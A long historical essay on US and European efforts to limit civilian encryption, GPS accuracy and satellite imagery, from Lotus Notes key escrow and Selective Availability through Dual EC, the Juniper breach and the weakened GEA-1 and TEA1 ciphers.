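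### Lotus Notes

Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, sold Notes, a program that large organisations used for email and shared documents. American customers got 64-bit keys, while foreign customers got 40-bit keys. In January 1996 Lotus announced a compromise with the government. The foreign edition would also have 64-bit keys, but the program would encrypt 24 of those bits with the NSA's public key and attach the result to the message. The NSA, which held the matching private key, could read those 24 bits at once and would have to search for only the remaining 40.

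With a machine as fast as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's, the NSA could therefore find a key in at most 12 seconds. A criminal gang or the French intelligence service might have needed six and a half years with the same machine, because each of the 24 bits doubled their work, making it nearly 17 million times greater than the NSA's.

In Lotus's defence, its foreign customers were better off than under the ordinary 40-bit rule, because their messages were no easier for the NSA to read and much harder for everyone else. The company had also announced the arrangement, though its customers did not necessarily know about it. In 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials were using the program.

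Clipper had two key holders and a procedure for releasing keys, but with Notes the NSA could start reading without anyone's permission. The arrangement also makes the 40-bit limit easier to understand. Officials accepted 64-bit keys once the NSA held 24 of the bits and still had only 40 to break. If they had worried about strong encryption as such, 64-bit keys should have troubled them no matter who held the 24 bits. Notes is the closest thing in the 1990s to a NOBUS weakness that a company installed on purpose and admitted to. Its safety depended on one private key, and anyone who stole that key would have reduced every foreign customer's protection to 40 bits.

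### The Zimmermann and Bernstein cases

Programmers who gave software away were harder to control than companies like Lotus, which had to bargain because it wanted to sell its product openly. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann finished Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He had hurried because a Senate bill suggested that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. He said he would share PGP only with other Americans, but it soon spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, two months before the government announced Clipper, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. Jarvis and Martin thought someone might have encouraged Customs to act in order to clear the way for Clipper, but they had no direct evidence.

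The NSA was apparently not very worried about PGP itself, which most people found too difficult to use. Baker said the agency expected criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann to write their own ciphers. He said it would gladly have left them alone if it could have kept every company earning more than $10 million a year out of encryption, because small developers made mistakes that the NSA could exploit. His remark fits poorly with the public case for restricting encryption. A careful terrorist could use PGP, but foreign businesses and offices would use whatever came with their software, so their messages were the ones that stronger encryption in Microsoft's products could hide.

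The rules also treated printed code differently from code on a disk. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained the source code of several ciphers, and anyone could send the book abroad. When Philip Karn asked to export the same code on a disk, the State Department refused. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed the case in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein noticed that the government restricted the export of encryption but allowed the export of hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint for detecting changes. So he wrote Snuffle, a small program that turned a hash function into a cipher. After failing for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel, in California, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. She reached the same conclusion about the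 new Commerce Department rules in 1997, and an appeals court upheld her in May 1999.

### The January 2000 relaxation

In September 1998 the administration stopped requiring key recovery for 56-bit products. A year later it announced that it would also drop limits on key length, and the new rules followed on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export retail encryption of any strength without a licence to private customers anywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Publicly available source code was free of restrictions if its authors charged no royalty.

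Foreign competition was a major source of pressure to relax the export controls. In 1996 the National Research Council said that the controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption, because few foreign companies built it into ordinary software. Many of the separate encryption programs that foreign companies sold had obvious weaknesses. The manual for one British program recommended keys of at least six characters but allowed keys of one. But by June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and at least 167 of them were strong. An economic institute predicted that the existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. A new bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors, well over half the House.

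William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, gave Jarvis and Martin another reason. He said that if foreigners were going to use strong encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". By his reasoning, the controls might start to harm the intelligence interest they had protected once foreign products became good enough.

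People involved disagreed about how much the lawsuits mattered. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's working group on encryption, said the lawsuits never came up as an important consideration in its policy papers. George thought they were the main reason key escrow ended. Jarvis and Martin sided with McConnell, but they were explaining the administration's decision to abandon escrow, which they dated to about 1997. Their interviews don't settle whether the appeals court's ruling of May 1999 influenced the announcement four months later.

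### The effect on intelligence

The government's best argument came from history. Baker, in *NSA and Silicon Valley*, recalled that everyone at the agency believed Allied codebreaking had shortened the Second World War and might have made victory possible, and that nobody wanted to face another enemy without an overwhelming advantage. Soviet encryption was so good that the NSA could only occasionally get past it, which made its other sources more valuable. On this view, delaying the spread of encryption by even a few years was worth some lost sales. The National Research Council agreed that the delay was real, but outsiders couldn't judge its value because the messages the NSA read in those years are still mostly secret.

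After the controls ended, the feared loss of intelligence didn't happen. The Cipher Brief, an outlet that covers national security, judged the damage to collection "minimal", because encryption was expensive, hard to install and slow, and few people used it. Meanwhile, the spread of the internet gave intelligence agencies what the outlet called a "golden age". CSIS's *The Crypto Wars Are Over* makes a similar point about the police. Some of the NSA's later success may have come from covertly weakening encryption products after 2000, so it is hard to say how the agency would have fared otherwise.

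Baker stood by the warnings when Jarvis and Martin spoke to him in 2021. By then, phones and messaging services had been encrypting ordinary people's conversations by default for several years. "We were right," he told them, adding that criminals and terrorists had begun to misuse strong encryption and that the worst consequences were still to come. He may be correct about the danger, but if it took some 20 years to appear, the restrictions of the 1990s delayed strong encryption when there was little need to.

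### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption remained in use after the rules that had required it ended. Many web servers kept their export-grade modes to stay compatible with old browsers, and programmers copied the code into new products. In March 2015 a team that included researchers from INRIA and Microsoft announced FREAK, an attack that exploited the exchange that determines how a browser and a server encrypt a connection.

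An attacker running a café's wireless network could intercept a customer's request to a shopping site for strong encryption and change it to a request for the export-grade kind. If the site still supported export-grade encryption, its server would reply with a 512-bit public key. The browser should have rejected this key, which it had not requested, but a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker then had to factor the 512-bit number, which in 2015 took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same number for long periods, so one calculation could unlock many connections.

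More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable when the team announced the attack. They included the public sites of the White House, the FBI and the NSA. The bug affected Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones, and Microsoft soon confirmed that it also affected Windows.

In May 2015, another group announced Logjam, an attack on the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It exploited a flaw in the protocol that all browsers followed, so it worked even on browsers without bugs. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same few 512-bit numbers. After about a week of calculations for each number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

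Neither group reported finding criminals who had used its attack, so the damage to the public may have been small. But both attacks relied on the 512-bit limit in the 1992 conditions. This limit was once nearly universal. Bernstein claimed on The cr.yp.to blog (2024) that 95 percent of secure web connections in the late 1990s were limited to RSA keys of that size. Browser makers disabled the old modes in 2015, 15 years after the rules ended.

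### Motives for the export rules and key escrow

The FBI seems to have believed what it told the public. In a classified 1992 report, it warned that unregulated cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities", nearly the same argument Freeh made in public. Its fear was mainly about the future. Dorothy Denning, who had advised the bureau and defended Clipper, later said that the FBI had not had much trouble with encryption at the time.

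The FBI was the most vocal supporter of the export controls, but the NSA had been the main adviser on licences since before Louis Freeh became FBI director, and its concern was interception. The public heard most about crime, which was the easiest reason to explain. It would be unfair to call that reason a coordinated cover story, since the NSA admitted its concern about interception to Congress.

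The government exempted itself, as it had with DES, and no export rule limited what the NSA could build or break. Clipper was a partial exception, because the government was willing to use it for some of its own calls.

The end of the controls is harder to interpret, since foreign products had weakened both the crime and the intelligence arguments. Best cites an estimate that criminal cases involving encryption were growing by 50 to 100 percent a year, so the danger to the public had not passed. The restrictions that the government kept in January 2000 are better evidence of its motives. A drug dealer in most countries could now buy the strongest retail encryption that American companies made, but a foreign government still needed a licence, and exporters had to report where their products went. Foreign governments were the NSA's main business and of little interest to the FBI's wiretappers.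 In July the administration announced that it would drop the licence requirement for the governments of the European Union and eight other countries. EPIC's *Previous Crypto Policy News* describes this as a response to the Union's decision to create its own "license free zone."

The 40-bit limit therefore seems to have mostly protected a government advantage, with crime as a sincere but secondary reason. Key escrow is a better example of mixed motives. The FBI badly wanted to keep its ability to wiretap, and it would have had reason to ask for the Clipper chip even if the NSA had not been intercepting foreign messages.

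## Limits on satellite navigation and satellite images, 1983 to 2023

In May 2000, less than four months after it relaxed encryption exports, the Clinton administration ended the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals. The Department of Defense called this error Selective Availability. According to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), its original name was "accuracy denial", and the military changed it in the late 1980s, when civilians began to use the system.

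### How the error worked

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough to find the receiver's position if its clock were perfect, but ordinary receivers have cheap, less accurate clocks, so they use a fourth satellite. This gives them four equations for four unknowns: three coordinates and the error in the receiver's clock.

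Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an 80-nanosecond error in a satellite's clock makes the measured distance wrong by about 24 metres. The arrangement of the satellites usually enlarges this error. If they are close together in the sky, a small error in one distance moves the calculated position a long way. If the typical error in each distance is 24 metres and the arrangement doubles it, the typical horizontal error is 48 metres. About 95 percent of readings fall within twice that, or 96 metres, which is close to the official figure of 100.

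The Pentagon had to give each satellite a different error, because a receiver would have treated an equal error on every satellite as an error in its own clock and still calculated the same position. The Pentagon could also falsify the orbital data that the satellites broadcast. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government paper from 2000, the errors varied in a way that stopped users from averaging them out quickly.

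Military receivers with keys had a specified accuracy of 21 metres, compared with 100 metres for civilian receivers by the same measure. The National Research Council estimated that civilian receivers would be accurate to about 30 metres without the deliberate error, and recent measurements had shown an accuracy of 5 to 10 metres. Most of the military's advantage in accuracy therefore came from making the civilian signal worse.

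### Korean Air Lines flight 007 and the Gulf War

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House (1983) promised to let civilian aircraft use GPS once the system was working, which it expected in 1988. The announcement did not mention accuracy. The airliner was hundreds of kilometres off course, so even a signal with a 100-metre error could have saved it.

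The Pentagon turned on the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals on 25 March 1990 and turned it off again in September. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August, and the American forces going to the Gulf had few military receivers. According to the National Research Council, the Pentagon bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers, and many units and individual soldiers ordered their own from the manufacturers. These receivers had no keys to remove the error, so it would have misled American troops.

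American troops in the Gulf War used GPS mainly to avoid getting lost. The 1st Infantry Division had to move 17,000 soldiers and more than 350 tanks 50 miles north across the desert, through rain and sandstorms. It did so with commercial Magellan receivers mounted in some of the tanks, according to Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998). An Iraqi lieutenant told the American commander that nobody left the road in that desert because they would get lost.

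The Pentagon could only switch the error on or off for the whole world, so the Iraqi army could have used the better signal too. American officials evidently thought their own troops would gain more from it during the war. They restored the error on 1 July 1991, four months after the fighting ended. They had designed the error for this kind of war, but switching it off makes sense if they were trying to preserve an advantage over the enemy.

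### Differential correction

By then civilian engineers had a way to remove the error without a key. They put a receiver at a point whose position surveyors had measured exactly, so they could calculate its true distance from each satellite. If the receiver measured a distance 24 metres too long, the station broadcast a correction of minus 24 metres for that satellite, and nearby receivers applied it to their own measurements. This method, called differential GPS, removes any error that the station and the user share, including atmospheric errors and those the Pentagon added deliberately.

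The corrections go out of date as the errors change. The National Research Council calculated that without the deliberate error, when clocks drift by about five parts in ten trillion, a correction would take 22 minutes to become wrong by 20 centimetres. The deliberate error changed much faster, so stations had to send new corrections more often, using radio capacity that could have carried safety warnings.

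Differential receivers were usually accurate to between one and seven metres, which was better than a military receiver working alone. Companies sold corrections in most of the populated areas of the world, and the US Coast Guard broadcast them to ships from beacons. The Coast Guard belonged to the Department of Transportation, so one federal department was paying to remove an error that another had added. The beacons would have been useful even without that error, because they also warned users when a satellite was faulty, and ships in harbours needed better accuracy than GPS alone could give.

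Pentagon officials told the National Research Council that enemies would probably use the plain civilian signal because it was easier, and that American forces could destroy or jam any differential stations. The Council's committee replied that anyone who could build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a station. A station was small and cheap, took less than an hour to install, and could transmit at low power in very short bursts, which would make it hard to find. Russia's GLONASS satellites were also broadcasting a signal about as accurate as undegraded GPS.

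The committee added that an error of 100 metres would hardly matter to someone attacking a city with chemical or explosive weapons. The error therefore gave more protection to small targets, such as a command post, than to ordinary civilians.

National security was the stated reason for the GPS error, but public safety was mostly a reason to remove it. Aviation Today reported that in 1999 tests, cargo pilots coming in to land could not tell from GPS whether another aircraft was on the runway or waiting beside it. Ambulance crews had trouble finding accident victims, and car navigation systems could be off by a block or two.

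### Regional denial

In 1995, the National Research Council recommended turning off the error in the civilian GPS signal immediately and, after three years, giving up the ability to restore it. To preserve the military's advantage, it wanted the armed forces to jam the civilian signal around a battlefield, which would also deny the enemy differential GPS. Their own forces could continue to use an encrypted military signal on a second frequency.

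American troops' receivers had difficulty finding the encrypted signal when the civilian one was unavailable, so jamming the civilian signal to deny it to an enemy could also have left the troops without GPS. The committee thought that the technology to solve this problem already existed and that troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

A clause in the U.S. Congress's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* would have banned the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals after 1 May 1996, unless the defense secretary submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians or American troops. The plan also had to include receivers that could better resist jamming.

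Pressure also came from businesses. Japanese companies were already installing 35,000 GPS receivers a month in cars in 1992, according to the Clinton Presidential Library's *Presidential Decision Directive, National Science and Technology Council 6*. In March 1996 President Clinton announced plans to end the error within ten years. His directive, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), promised the armed forces enough time and money to prepare, and told the Pentagon to find ways to prevent hostile use so that the United States "retains a military advantage". From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to keep the error.

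In December 1998 Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications and intelligence, asked the staff of the Joint Chiefs to plan for the end of the deliberate GPS error. Their working groups, which included the NSA and the CIA, took 14 months. At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) on 1 May, Money said that the Pentagon had refused to turn off the error until it could deny GPS to an enemy in another way. A test around February finally convinced the Pentagon that it could. Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000) described Money's condition as technology that "protects the advantage of the warfighter".

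Money would not tell reporters how the new method worked or how large an area it could cover, but he said a war in the Balkans would not cause problems for someone in Berlin or Athens. Until then the Pentagon had made GPS less accurate for everyone all the time. Now it could keep its military advantage by denying GPS to people in one region during a war. This was much better for almost all civilians, though probably worse for those in the region.

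The civilian signal improved that night on every receiver, without new equipment. In *Flight International*, Lopez described tests done soon afterwards from a moving vehicle in south-east England. The average position was within 13.8 metres of the true location, and every position was within 32 metres.

### Motives for the GPS error

Few people had expected the decision to come before 2003. Some observers thought Clinton wanted to help Vice President Gore's election campaign, or to strengthen the American position at a radio conference in Istanbul the following week. RCR Wireless' *White House may relax GPS policy to improve accuracy* had reported that the announcement might coincide with the conference. Money denied that this was the motive, though he agreed that the news would be welcome there. Others suspected that the administration wanted to stop the European Union from building Galileo,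 its own navigation system.

The suspicion about Galileo was partly right. In a secret memo to Clinton on 28 April, Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, and Neal Lane, the science adviser, wrote that a decision now might influence the Europeans, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development" (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026). When a reporter asked three days later whether competing systems had helped to prompt the decision, James Baker, who ran the government's weather and ocean agency, said that other countries' plans were "not really a driver". He may have been right about the main reason, since Berger and Lane mentioned Galileo only after the military and civilian arguments, but his answer hid the hope they had expressed to the president.

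The secret and public accounts agree that the error had a military purpose, and neither supports calling national security a pretext. Berger and Lane told Clinton that the error was there "to provide a military advantage" by reducing civilian accuracy. They reported that Defense Secretary William Cohen now thought it had minimal military use and that the benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed that use. Censors have blacked out nearly all of Cohen's letter, so his detailed reasons remain secret. Money said publicly that the United States used GPS to guide its weapons and wanted to stop an adversary from doing the same.

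Officials were less open about whether the error might return. In their public talking points, they said the United States did not intend to use it again. But Clinton ordered Cohen to do nothing that would prevent its reactivation. Berger and Lane explained in their memo that the capability would be expensive to remove and might be useful against a sudden threat.

The armed forces and other users whom the Pentagon approved were always exempt from the deliberate error in GPS, and they kept their encrypted signal when the error ended. Encryption made it harder for an enemy to deceive American receivers with false signals. It also forced enemies to rely on the civilian signal, which American forces could jam.

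The timing suggests that the military advantage mattered most. In 1995 the National Research Council called the deliberate GPS error nearly useless against a capable enemy, but the Pentagon kept it for five more years, until it had a replacement. This could have been reasonable caution if the Pentagon still believed that enemies would not bother with differential GPS. Even so, it made ending the limit conditional on its own forces' readiness. In this case, protecting Americans from attack and keeping a military advantage were nearly the same aim, and the government acknowledged both.

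### Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou

The National Research Council had hoped that ending the error might prevent rival systems. In a joint study that Lopez quoted, the Council and the National Academy of Public Administration had warned that the error "sustains foreign doubts" about the American commitment to offer GPS to the world. The dates only weakly support the conclusion that the error caused other countries to build their own satellites.

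The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite in October 1982, more than seven years before the Pentagon began deliberately adding error to the civilian GPS signal. The Soviet armed forces would not have relied on an American military system, however accurate it was.

China approved its BeiDou system in 1994 and launched the first satellites in 2000. Chinese officers later claimed that their army had lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 because the United States had interfered with GPS. No public evidence confirms this, and China had approved BeiDou two years before the alleged incident. The incident, or the belief in it, may have encouraged China to expand BeiDou from a regional system to a global one, which it completed in 2020. A general fear that the United States could deny access to GPS probably explains much of China's decision to build BeiDou. The 100-metre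 error in civilian GPS does not explain it, because China could have corrected the error with differential stations.

Galileo is the best test, because Europeans were American allies and had less reason to fear losing access to GPS. European governments agreed to fund its development in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped adding error to the civilian signal. If accuracy had been their main complaint, they should have lost interest by then. They also wanted jobs and a share of a growing market. But President Jacques Chirac of France warned in December 2001 that Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States without its own system. Regional denial did not remove this worry, since Washington could still decide when and where GPS would be available.

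The new method also gave the United States an interest in Galileo's design. An early European plan would have put a Galileo signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, so jamming one would have jammed both. In 2004 the two sides agreed to separate the signals. Europe got an independent system, and the United States kept its ability to jam civilian signals during a war without losing its own military signal.

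On 18 September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the equipment for adding the error. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*, this made the 2000 decision permanent. The change did not affect regional denial, which the government had publicly reaffirmed during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

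### Commercial satellite images

In the early 1990s the best pictures of the Earth from space came from secret military satellites. Russia had begun to sell pictures with a resolution of two metres, where each dot covered a square two metres wide, and a French company was selling less detailed ones. American companies wanted to compete, and a 1992 law made it easier for them to get licences from the Commerce Department.

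In March 1994 President Clinton issued a policy that allowed US companies to sell satellite images with a resolution of about one metre. The government could order a company to stop taking or distributing images when they might endanger national security, international obligations or foreign policy, a power known in the industry as shutter control. Companies also had to keep records of what their satellites had photographed and use a data format that the government could read while such an order was in force, so the government could keep using images that a company had to withhold from its customers.

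The rules included this exemption for the state from the start. The government also had its own reconnaissance satellites, which were believed to be much better than any commercial one. Its stated reason, foreign policy, was unusually broad and could include almost anything, from protecting troops to avoiding embarrassment for an ally.

In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel, a US ally, that were more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman sponsored the amendment. The Commerce Department set the limit at a resolution of two metres and also applied it to the West Bank and Gaza. An ordinary car takes up about two pixels at that resolution, compared with about 50 at 40 centimetres, which is enough to distinguish it from a small truck.

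Supporters of the amendment feared that Israel's enemies would use the pictures to choose targets. This was a serious concern because Israel is small and many of its military bases are close to its borders. But the limit also affected archaeologists and people investigating damage in Gaza. By 2012 the European manufacturer Airbus was selling images with a resolution of about 50 centimetres, and a hostile government could buy them. The amendment tied the limit to what was available abroad, but the Commerce Department left it unchanged until July 2020, when it reduced the figure to 40 centimetres. For much of that time the rule could not have kept detailed pictures from a determined attacker. Deference to Israel or bureaucratic inertia would explain the delay better than a careful judgement about danger.

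### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

When the US government began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, it controlled access to the best commercial satellite images of the area by buying exclusive rights to them. The images came from Ikonos, a satellite owned by the American company Space Imaging, and had a resolution of one metre. The Pentagon's mapping agency paid about $1.9 million a month for two months for the rights to pictures of Afghanistan and the surrounding area.

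The agency had a plausible use for the pictures. They covered more ground than its own satellites could easily photograph, and it could share them with allies because they were unclassified. It did not need exclusive rights for either purpose. Exclusivity kept the images from the Taliban, and also from journalists and aid organisations that wanted to check reports of civilian deaths. Shutter control would have had the same effect, but news organisations had long argued that it violated the First Amendment, and an order might have led to a lawsuit. A purchase also required no public finding that the pictures were dangerous.

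Critics called the contract "checkbook shutter control". The Pentagon's motive is hard to judge, because it could have signed the contract to protect troops, to avoid bad publicity, or both. If it had only wanted to hide troop movements, it could have delayed the pictures by a few days, since old images of bomb damage would have been of little use to the Taliban. This makes it more likely that the Pentagon wanted to control publicity, but does not prove it.

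### The end of the resolution limits

The US government also limited the detail of commercial images of the rest of the world. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could take images with a resolution of 41 centimetres, but its operator had to reduce the resolution to 50 centimetres for ordinary customers. The government could buy the originals. In 2014, after lobbying by American companies that faced foreign competition, the Commerce Department agreed to let them sell images with resolutions as fine as 25 centimetres.

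A 2020 rule based the whole system on whether similar images were available from foreign sources. The Commerce Department put each satellite into one of three groups.

| What the satellite can produce | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| Images much like those available from foreign sources | Few, and no shutter control |
| Images much like those available only from other American companies | Shutter control |
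| Images that nobody else sells | Shutter control, and possible temporary conditions on the new capability |

The temporary conditions could normally last no longer than three years. In August 2023 the department removed 39 of them, including several limits on radar satellites, which can take pictures at night and through cloud. American radar companies had complained that foreign competitors were already selling similar images.

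These relaxations are weak evidence of motives, because foreign competition had weakened both reasons for the limits, as it had with encryption. The government's right to buy sharper pictures than ordinary customers could get from the same satellites is also inconclusive, since it is consistent with both a fear of misuse and a wish to keep a state advantage.

Before the 2023 relaxation, the government had never publicly used its formal power to halt commercial images. Being a customer gave it some of the same influence. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that distributed images from Maxar, an American satellite company. The suspension lasted a few days and coincided with a pause in military aid and intelligence sharing, while the administration was pressing Ukraine to negotiate. Ukraine could still try to buy images elsewhere. The administration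 used access to the images as leverage over a friendly government, and did not claim that Ukraine was likely to misuse them.

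## Weakened standards and withheld software flaws after 2000

After January 2000, private customers in most countries could buy American encryption of any strength. The NSA could no longer count on export rules to keep their messages easy to read, and it relied more on secret methods. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described the SIGINT Enabling Project, which spent about $250 million a year influencing commercial products so that the agency could get past their encryption.

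A company that bought a 40-bit program in 1996 could find out that it was weak and take precautions. Users of a secretly weakened product think they are safe, so they may trust it with information they would never have sent through the 40-bit program.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers because its keys must be hard to guess. A computer collects a little randomness from physical events, then uses a formula called a pseudorandom number generator to turn it into as many numbers as it needs. The generator keeps a secret internal number, its state, and updates it at each step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the later outputs, including future keys.

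Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random number generator that the NSA supplied to NIST, the federal standards agency. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. At each step it combines its internal state with P to get the next state, and with Q to get the output. P is a multiple of Q, and someone who knows which multiple can use an output to calculate the next state. Without the multiple, working back from an output to the state is impractical. Nobody has published a practical way to find the multiple from the points, but whoever chose the constants could easily have picked the multiple first and calculated the points from it. They could then have seen some output from any device that used those constants and predicted what it would generate next.

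In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked Don Johnson, a colleague in industry, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He said the NSA had "kyboshed" another way of choosing Q and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) points out that the rejected method would have made it much harder for the designers to hold a private key.

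According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the weakness to a standards committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with instructions for generating new points but advised users against it, and a product had to use the NSA's points to get a federal security certificate.

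Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow announced the possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the generator and wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. The lack of evidence was a poor reason for confidence, because a person who had the numbers would leave no sign of having them.

Most cryptographers then assumed that nobody would use Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than its alternatives. After the 2013 disclosures, they checked and found it in dozens of commercial products. It was the default generator in a software library from RSA Security, whose president had argued against key recovery in the 1990s. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product.

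Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive directorate, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had told the standards committee that nobody else would choose anything so ugly and slow. This is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make it the default. George also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in real life, which Bernstein and colleagues had just done as part of a larger team. The team put its own constants into four software libraries and, in most of its tests, recovered the generator's state in between two seconds and three hours.

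Of all the cases so far, this one comes closest to pretext, although no public document proves that the NSA kept the private number. According to the *New York Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and one called the effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". The public reason for accepting such a slow generator was that it gave users "increased assurance".

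NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013 and withdrew its support in 2014. It said it "no longer had full trust" in the assumptions behind the generator's security.

### The attack on Juniper

Juniper Networks, a Californian company, sold a firewall called NetScreen that also encrypted traffic between an organisation's offices. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to NetScreen. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cited an unnamed former intelligence official and three unnamed Juniper employees, who said that the Department of Defense had made the addition a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected back door. The department, a large Juniper customer and the NSA's parent, declined to discuss the matter.

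Juniper used its own value for Q and has never explained how it generated that value. It also said that a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anyone could see it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, analysed the software and found that a programming error made it skip the second generator. The 2008 release that introduced this error also lengthened the random numbers that the firewall sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes, so the change made the attack practical for anyone who knew the private number. The researchers could not tell from the software why Juniper had made these changes, or whether anyone knew the number.

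In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper's network and replaced the Q value in its software with their own. Official releases contained the intruders' value from that autumn until December 2015. The output looked as random as before, so neither customers nor testers could have noticed the change. Bloomberg, citing an internal document and two people involved in the investigation, identified the intruders as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. NetScreen's customers included large banks, telephone companies and parts of the US government, but no victim other than Juniper has come forward.

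Opponents of key escrow had mostly warned that thieves might steal the keys. The intruders at Juniper did not need to steal one, because they could alter the software to work with a key they already had. A NOBUS weakness therefore stays exclusive only as long as others cannot alter the software that contains it.

Juniper told Congress that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the break-in. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who had examined the software, called this technically true, since the intruders got in another way, but said it missed the point. According to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, NSA officials told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC, but the agency later said it could not find the report.

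### GEA-1 and TEA1

Two European ciphers from the 1990s were also much weaker than they appeared, and they stayed in use long after governments relaxed that decade's export rules. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry body, issued both and kept their designs secret.

The GEA-1 cipher protected data on early mobile phone networks. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that its 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of protection. The cipher spreads its key across three internal registers. Two of these together have 2^64 possible starting arrangements, but the way GEA-1 fills them allows only 2^40. To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers generated a million similar designs at random. The weakest still allowed 2^55 arrangements, about 33,000 times as many as in GEA-1.

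TEA1 is one of four original ciphers for TETRA, a radio system used by police forces, armies, railways and power companies. In 2023 Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, reported that TEA1 cuts its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An ordinary laptop could find the shortened key in about a minute. TEA4, which few people use, cuts its key to 56 bits.

| Cipher | Stated key length | Effective length | Reduction in the work of trying every key |
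|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 17 million times |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 280 trillion times |
| TEA4 | 80 bits | 56 bits | 17 million times |

GEA-1's effective key length was reduced by 24 bits, the same number of key bits that Lotus Notes had encrypted for the NSA. Lotus announced its arrangement, which gave the bits only to the NSA, but anyone who found the undisclosed weakness in GEA-1 could exploit it.

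Export rules explain the weakness of both GEA-1 and TEA1 fairly well. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Leurent 2022) quotes a design document which required that GEA-1 be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". ETSI later confirmed to reporters that these rules had limited its strength. When France relaxed its rules in 1998, for example, the change covered only encryption of up to 40 bits. The evidence about TEA1 is more direct. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that a cipher with a full 80 bits of strength "wouldn't be exportable". He also said that the group of experts who designed TEA1 had included members of governments.

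Export rules can explain why the key was short, but not why customers thought it was long. Manufacturers could learn the real length under a confidentiality agreement, and at least some officials knew it. In 2006 an American diplomatic cable about Italian radios for Iran described their encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). Railways and power companies that bought the same cipher did not have this information. Murgatroyd said customers were responsible for making sure their systems were secure enough, though he agreed that this was difficult when the cipher was secret.

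ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor", saying that export regulations had determined the strength of the encryption. Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is very doubtful, because by early 1997 amateurs could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, and at that speed they could have broken a 32-bit key in about 50 seconds. After ETSI made a similar claim, Midnight Blue broke TEA1 on a 1998 laptop.

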